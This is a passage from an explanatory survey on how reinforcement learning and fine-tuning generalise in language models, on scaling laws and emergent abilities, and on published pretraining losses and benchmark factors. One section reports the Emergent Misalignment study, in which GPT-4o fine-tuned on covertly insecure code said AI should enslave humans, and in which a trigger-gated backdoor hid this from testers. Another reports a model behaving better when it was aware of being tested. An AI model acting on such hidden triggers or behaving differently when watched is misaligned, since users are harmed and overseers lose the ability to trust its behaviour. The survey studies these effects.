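Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. For a new problem, let $M$ be the set of valid strategies, meaning those that can solve it, and $S$ the set that training has reinforced most. If $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability of choosing a set of strategies, the trained model's chance of choosing a valid one is

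$$P_{\text{RL}}(\text{valid}) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

The numerator is the base probability of strategies that are both reinforced and valid, and the denominator is that of all reinforced strategies. RL discards the strategies outside $S$ and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for those inside it.

Suppose the base model chooses among three strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second works on the new problem, so its initial chance of choosing a valid strategy is 0.3. If training reinforces the first and second strategies, that chance rises to 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375. If training reinforces the first and third, it falls to 0. Training can therefore make the same base model better or worse at the new problem, depending on which strategies worked in training.

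To determine $S$, the model looks at which strategies solve the training problems and gives more weight to training problems that resemble the new one:

$$S = \arg\max_z \sum_i c_i \, \mathbb{1}[z \text{ solves training problem } i].$$

Here $z$ is a strategy, and $c_i$ measures how much the new problem overlaps with training problem $i$ in the language model's internal features. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the strategy solves that training problem and 0 otherwise. Two language models can represent the same problems differently and start with different preferences, so identical training can help one and harm the other. If a new problem overlaps with none of the training problems, training does not change the choice of strategy.

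Under the same assumptions, SFT reinforces only the strategy that each worked solution uses. In the example above, suppose either the first or the second strategy can solve a training problem. RL keeps both, but if the worked solution uses the first, SFT keeps only that one, and the model's chance of solving the new problem drops to zero. This offers one reason why SFT tends to cause more forgetting, and why it matters whose solutions the model imitates.

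It also follows from the formula that Pass@N can rise without any new strategy. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If RL raises the success rate to 1%, success in 1,024 attempts becomes almost certain, even though the model already had the strategy. Pass@N falls when RL suppresses the only strategies that work on a problem.

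However, the formula can't settle whether RL ever adds strategies, because it assumes a fixed list in which every strategy already has a probability above zero. It shows that reweighting would be enough to produce the gains in Pass@N, but not that it did. It also describes the end of very long training with almost no penalty for departing from the base model. If one strategy solved 100 equally similar training problems and another solved 99, the formula would leave only the first. Real training stops long before that, so the formula is better for predicting the direction of change than for calculating a score.

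### What pretraining has to supply

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch, so they knew exactly what pretraining contained and could test when RL goes beyond the base model. The models learned from artificial word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo. Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then ran RL on easier or harder problems and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

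On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised Pass@1 but never Pass@128. When models were tested on longer problems, training them with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised Pass@128, by up to 42%. The base model could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, so RL had some successes to reinforce. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were mostly too hard to learn from.

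This suggests how Yue and colleagues and *ProRL* could both be right. The mathematics and programming tests that Yue and colleagues used cover material common in pretraining data, so the base model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. *ProRL* also trained on less familiar puzzles, where the model had more room to improve. The general agent in Kinetix likewise needed only a few early successes to learn a hard level.

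A second experiment tested whether a model can apply reasoning from one setting to another. The pretraining data contained problems with up to 20 operations in the first setting but only the simplest problems in the second, and the researchers varied the share of these simple problems. Half of the RL problems then came from each setting. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model did not learn to solve problems there during RL. With 1%, it could solve even problems with 20 operations after RL.

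The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to large models, which train on far more text and far more varied tasks. But the experiment shows that RL may need only a little earlier experience, and can fail without it. This makes it harder to credit RL alone for success on an unfamiliar task, since a rare type of document in the pretraining data could have made that success possible.

### Good methods that don't carry over

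A model can learn a sound method in training and still abandon it on a harder version of the task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that changes strings of digits. The model had to find two different inputs that produce a given output. For example, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. If the output is 31, the first digit of the input must be 3 or 8 and the second 1 or 6, so 31, 36, 81 and 86 all work. A model can derive the answers this way, one digit at a time, or try whole strings until one works.

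After RL on 18 functions, the model solved about 90% of problems with six new functions and used derivation in 85% of its answers. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model had to find three to six inputs instead of two. On the three harder kinds of test, the model used derivation in less than 50% of its answers. When the functions also changed the length of the string, which no training function did, accuracy fell to 6%. In most of the failures, the model tried string after string until it ran out of tokens.

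The model was still trying to do the right task, unlike in goal misgeneralisation, where an agent pursues the wrong goal. It also hadn't learned a shortcut in training, because derivation is the method one would want it to learn. The formula from Cheng and colleagues offers a possible explanation. If the harder problems overlap little with the training problems, training hardly changes which strategy the model chooses for them, and it reverts to its earlier habits. This would fit if the model often tried whole strings before RL.

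Pang and Wang reduced the failure by mixing in functions that have exactly one input for each output. These problems make derivation easier to complete because each step leaves less uncertainty, though they aren't clearly harder and are less like the tests, which ask for several answers. On the harder tests, the mixture nearly doubled the use of derivation and greatly improved accuracy, while accuracy on the original kind of problem stayed about the same. Two models with the same score on familiar problems can therefore differ a lot in how they handle unfamiliar ones.

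Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. He et al., whose models learned little about sequences from practising single operations, found the widest gap in tasks whose steps branch and later merge, such as building a segment tree, which stores summaries of different parts of a list. All their models were close to perfect at the individual steps. On the complete task, the score of the model trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. The model trained on complete tasks did much better, though it also got much worse on larger problems.

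### Agents moved from one world to another

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments have different rules, and all require the agent to act over many steps. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld a set of household tasks, SciWorld a laboratory, and Sokoban a puzzle about pushing a box to a target.

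The model initially almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the team gave it a short period of RL and then SFT on examples from three of the environments. The table gives success rates from that starting point, averaged over three runs. Figures for the training environment are the starting scores plus the reported gains.

| Trained on | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
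|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent got much better in the environment it was trained on and worse in all the others. The size of the loss had little to do with how similar two environments look. Training on ALFWorld reduced the SciWorld score more than training on Sokoban did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms.

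Liu and colleagues think that agents lose less performance in other environments when their training environment gives them more text to process and requires longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, so they tested the first part by adding irrelevant text to the training observations. For example, an ALFWorld room could contain a monitor showing a page from an online shop. The total success rate in the other environments rose by 33% for the agent trained on WebShop, 7% for the one trained on ALFWorld, and 6% for the one trained on Sokoban. The WebShop agent scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, which was higher than its score before training.

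Explicit reasoning made a bigger difference in some cases. The agent trained on ALFWorld succeeded at 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it wrote out its reasoning before acting, and at 1.0% when it didn't. The starting score was 38.3%, so the agent that reasoned still lost ability, though much less, and the result isn't evidence that reasoning produces transfer. The agent trained without reasoning was also tested without it, which may account for part of its low score. Agents trained on WebShop or SciWorld, however, did slightly better in Sokoban without reasoning.

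The initial SFT included examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, and later RL did less damage to the model's abilities in those domains. It didn't include Sokoban, and after RL on WebShop the model's Sokoban score fell by 36%, compared with a 2% rise in a model that had skipped the SFT. Protecting some domains with SFT may therefore leave others more vulnerable to later RL, which is a problem if nobody knows where the agent will be used.

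### Looking for transfer inside the network

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the cause of transfer in models' internal activity. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with both RL and SFT on the same mathematics data. They compared each trained model with its base model using a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that describes both models' activity using one shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each may correspond to a pattern or function in the models.

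SFT quickly produced many features specific to the trained model, and these changed little during the rest of training. RL produced fewer such features and mostly changed how strongly the model used existing ones. This fits the idea that RL largely reweights what a model can already do, though a crosscoder may miss some of what happens inside a network.

Shi and colleagues then took five tests of general knowledge and collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions, and kept those that appeared in all five tests. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Switching them off made the RL models get between 14% and 46% of these questions wrong. Amplifying them in the base models, with no further training, made those models get between 12.5% and 56% of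 the questions right.

That seems to show that the base models had the knowledge and failed to use it, but the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. The base model had got all of them wrong, so changing its answers could only raise its score. With four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option gives the right one a third of the time. Several of the reported gains are close to that figure, so they mean little unless random features have a much smaller effect. The features also had effects in the expected direction on two tests that Shi and colleagues had not used to find them, which is some evidence that they do more than disturb the model.

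Transfer also varied between the two models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, the smaller model rose from 20.1%, about what guessing would give, to 50.5% after RL, while the larger one fell slightly from 77.6% to 76.1%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the smaller model so much about everyday life. The training more probably helped it use or express knowledge it already had.

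### When the wrong thing transfers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made both of Cheng and colleagues' models slightly worse at refusing harmful requests, although none of the problems involved such requests. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a much more striking side effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming.

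On a set of such questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The training examples contained no such statements. Betley and colleagues chose the questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

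The models were trained with SFT, which had transferred poorly in the studies of mathematics. So SFT can have very broad effects, even if they aren't the ones a developer wants. A model that writes worse code after training on bad code has learned roughly what the examples show. If it also becomes hostile in conversation, it has generalised much further.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind it. One possible explanation resembles the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is more likely to be malicious in other ways.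 Training on the examples may make the model more likely to write as such a person would.

The researchers could also hide the effect from anyone who tested the model without knowing its trigger. When they trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a certain trigger, its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

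## How generality changes with scale

Most of the models in these training experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. A larger model might need less practice to transfer a skill, or it might just know more facts. Researchers test this by comparing models of different scale, but "scale" can mean any of at least six quantities, which have different effects.

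### Six quantities

A model's parameters are its adjustable weights, and its training data is counted in tokens. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. For a standard transformer, this is about six operations per parameter for each training token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens uses about as much compute as one with 60 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

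The variety of training tasks can change while other measures of scale stay the same. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a network with too few training tasks got worse at new ones when it trained on more data from the same tasks. AdA's scores on new tasks rose with the sizes of both its task pool and its network.

Reinforcement learning needs additional compute because the model has to attempt many problems. A user can also apply more compute to a finished model by letting it reason for longer or sampling several answers.

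Extra compute at answer time can sometimes replace a larger model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra compute while it answered mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total compute equal. The small model could do better on problems it already solved some of the time. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, since extra attempts do little for a model that almost never succeeds.

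None of the six measures generality. Cognizant's small transformer, for example, solved most of a set of ARC puzzles but could do nothing else.

### A law for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula fits the pretraining loss of a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens:

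$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The estimates were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, with loss in nats (bits multiplied by about 0.69). Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18%.

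DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. An infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would do no better than Chinchilla, because the constant 1.69 and the data term of 0.25 already add up to 1.94.

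The exact numbers are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and argued that the original error margins were implausibly narrow.

The formula predicts a model's average loss but not its abilities. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%, and the formula gives no way to predict that gain from a drop of 0.06 in loss. The same drop could come from slightly better predictions of every token or much better predictions of a few, and these would have very different effects on a model's abilities. The formula's constants are also specific to one training method and one collection of text, so a developer who improves either can reach a lower loss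 with the same $N$ and $D$.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Although loss falls smoothly as models grow, scores on particular tasks often don't rise smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples, including three-digit addition, on which small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

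If abilities really appear in sudden jumps as models grow, a developer can't use small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model's errors are independent, and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

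| Accuracy on each step (%) | All ten steps correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 0.6 |
| 70 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 10.7 |
| 90 | 34.9 |
| 95 | 59.9 |
| 99 | 90.4 |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. As its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, the model still fails almost every time. A rise from 80% to 95% increases its success rate on the whole task from about 11% to 60%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 60% accuracy per step, the model has a better than even chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so a researcher would probably conclude that it lacks the ability entirely.

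Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they gave partial credit for answers with some correct digits, performance improved gradually with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench were measured with one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. One requires an exact match, and the other requires the model to rank the right option first.

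This explanation is convincing for many of the jumps, but they still matter. A person who asks for a sum wants every digit to be right, and a program with one broken line may not run at all. Developers who measure accuracy on each step may see a jump coming, but only if they know what the steps are, which is easy for addition and much harder for tasks such as finding a new proof.

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, even when one was small and had trained for a long time and the other was larger and had trained briefly. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, models scored at chance or near zero until their loss fell to about 2.2, and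 then they improved steadily. On the multiple-choice tests, the threshold remained when the researchers scored models on the probability they gave to the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump.

This suggests that size matters mostly because it lowers loss. But all the models used the same data and tokenizer, and none was trained with reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues found that different kinds of network with nearly equal losses differed widely on in-context tasks. The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't transfer to another company's models, since loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it.

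### When larger models did worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and described eleven of them in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had memorized the saying better. In another, the model must redefine π as 462 and give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3.

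Inverse scaling, in which larger models score worse, often reversed in still larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the Inverse Scaling Prize, on eleven tasks from that contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, while on six, scores fell at first and then rose again. The researchers suggest that these six tasks contain an easier distracting task, such as completing a famous quote, and that small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and large models can also do what the instruction asks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 100% on another of the tasks, which tests whether a model can judge a bet separately from its outcome.

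McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview was still somewhat biased towards familiar text. More reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that someone has an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and asked how many fruits there are. Some reasoning models made more mistakes on questions like this as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant number. So an upward or downward trend over one range of scale may not continue beyond it.

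### A curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent of the pretraining law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time. They fitted a model's success rate after $C$ hours of RL with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

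$R_0$ is the success rate before RL, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $b$ controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, $b$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 1,000 hours. It then reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 50% after 3,000 and 56% after 9,000, so the first tripling of compute adds ten points and the second adds six.

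A forecast based on the first half of a 100,000-hour training run closely matched the rest. In the same study, some choices, such as how to normalise rewards, mostly changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. The method that performs best in a short run can therefore be overtaken by others as training continues.

The main experiments measured the success rate on mathematics problems held out from the same collection used for training. A developer can use the curve to decide whether more training on mathematics is worthwhile, but not to predict whether it will help with planning or reading. Cheng and colleagues found gains and losses on those tasks that differed between two models. In these fits, the success rate under RL levels off well below 100%, though longer training on more varied tasks might raise that ceiling.

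### OpenAI publishes its losses

Companies had rarely disclosed the pretraining losses of their leading models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with figures going back to GPT-3.5. The figures are log-perplexities, or average losses per token. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of about 0.99 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The equivalent number is 2.5 for GPT-4, at about 0.91, and would be 2.1 for a model at 0.76.

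Pachocki argues that these small-looking changes are the main source of new general abilities. In his account, pretraining creates abilities and later stages such as RL draw them out. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, which OpenAI then developed into its reasoning models. OpenAI's models below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results.

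He stresses that nobody could tell in advance which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know which ones and that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. As with the Chinchilla formula, a developer may know roughly what loss the next model will have without knowing what it will be able to do.

The series is much weaker evidence about causes than the experiment by Du and colleagues, who kept the data fixed and used no RL. OpenAI's newer models differ from the older ones in almost everything, including the amount of RL and how long they can reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the mathematical results came with the lower loss but points out that everything else was improving at the same time. The lower loss may still have been necessary for those results. To find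 out, OpenAI would have to give an older base model the same RL and time to reason, and the essay reports no such comparison.

### Five years of progress in eight and a half months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots OpenAI's log-perplexity against release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.11 would take five years at the earlier rate and about eight and a half months at the later one.

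The fit uses at most 13 models and leaves out an unreleased one. Since the later line covers less than a year, one or two models can change its slope considerably. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, METR estimated a speed-up of about 4 to 10 times. METR also found that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, had sped up much less.

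OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation of its research, though AI contributed to the design of its most recent models. The essay doesn't separate the effects of parameters, data and better methods, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from scaling in the sense of the Chinchilla formula.

### What could distort the curve

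The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on this measure most, but he acknowledges that it would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. One reason to suspect this is that recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they could improve much more at predicting OpenAI's programs than at predicting medical articles.

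In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one mixture generally did well on the others. This makes the choice of code less worrying, but Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models, which could have specialised more.

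Another complication is that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/950 = 0.96 per token. A newer model with a loss of 0.91 would therefore predict the file better than GPT-4 does. The switch could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI has changed tokenizers again.

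Microsoft avoided the problem of differing tokenizers by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, which Microsoft describes as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the figure, suggested that companies could report bits per byte in future, since the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

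The lowest achievable loss is unknown because nobody knows how much of the code is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects improvements near this floor to look smaller but matter more. A straight line through the losses is the same wherever the floor is, but a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60 and only 13% if it is 0.30.

### What Anthropic's curve adds

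Pachocki had proposed using loss, along with other measures, as a basis for common limits on how quickly companies develop more capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a basis for such limits. His main objection is that it leaves out RL, a limitation Pachocki had acknowledged.

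Kaplan published Anthropic's losses, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The table gives some of the values 机器之心 reports from his charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
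| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the shapes of Claude's and GPT's loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude's lower numbers therefore don't mean that it predicts text better than GPT. The AECI scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

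Losses for Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup was smaller. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 0.018 a year. From Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to the unreleased November model, they fell about 0.043 a year, a little over twice as fast. This supports the view that pretraining sped up at more than one company, but the comparison is rough because it uses so few points, and unlike METR's fit, it includes an unreleased model.

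GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A cap on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Moving from GPT-4o to the larger model GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and added 10 points. Moving from GPT-4o to o1, which had much more RL and reasoned at length, added 15.5 points without lowering the loss.

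Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. The loss of OpenAI's models changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. The tokenizer may hide some improvement in pretraining, so "nearly all" could be too strong, but post-training clearly contributed a great deal.

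Even among recent Claude models, gains in score aren't proportional to drops in loss. The loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the score rose by nearly the same amount each time, 4.7 points and then 4.8. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a lower score.

All of this is compatible with Pachocki's claim that pretraining creates the abilities that RL draws out. RL may have needed a base as good as GPT-4o's to produce a model like o3, just as the small models of Zhang, Neubig and Yue needed some earlier experience of a setting before RL helped there. But if OpenAI could keep finding new abilities in nearly the same base for years, that base's pretraining loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

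Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's abilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, as reported by 机器之心, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan explains that better methods have contributed so much that loss now reflects a model's abilities far better than compute does. Anthropic still needs very large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

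Kaplan also has preliminary evidence that stronger base models generalise better from training in good behaviour. Four Claude models went through similar post-training, and Anthropic's automated audits then scored them for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the smallest base, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This could mean that a stronger base learns more of what the training was meant to teach. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be part of why it behaved better.

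### How much improves at the same loss

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress is not reflected in lower loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. After he adjusted for differences in tokenizers, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as their overall progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

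Ivanov attributes the improvement at fixed loss mainly to post-training, but release date reflects everything that changed over time, including any pretraining changes that improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss. The 19 models are all reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, or to companies that could no longer lower their losses and had to put all their effort into RL.

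The improvement may also be uneven across tasks. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress and found that progress on three of them sped up at about the time companies started to use more RL, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so Epoch could not separate their effects. Progress continued in a straight line on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because companies had not aimed their RL at such restricted conditions. If so, the gains from RL were narrower than they appeared on the other three measures.

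## What released models show across benchmarks and in use

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and researchers have measured how strongly across hundreds of released models. A single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is useful only because of this correlation. But the researchers did not control how the models were trained, so the evidence shows which abilities occur together but not which training produced them.

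### How to extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explains this. Researchers can look for a similar pattern using language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. If $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, principal component analysis gives the model an overall score

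$$G(m) = \sum_j v_j z_{mj},$$

where the weights $v_j$, whose squares must add up to 1, make the overall scores differ as much as possible between models. This weighted sum is the first principal component. If all the weights are positive, it works as a general factor, because a high overall score then means good results across the board.

The share of the variation that this component captures depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the share is

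$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 between every pair, the first principal component accounts for 75% of the variation. With no correlation, it accounts for 8%, one benchmark's share of the total. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

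### One dimension or several

Four analyses of language models' benchmark scores each found one dominant dimension. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied factor analysis to open models listed on the website Hugging Face. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components and included only models that had been pretrained but not post-trained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The fourth analysis is *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

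| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the main dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80 |
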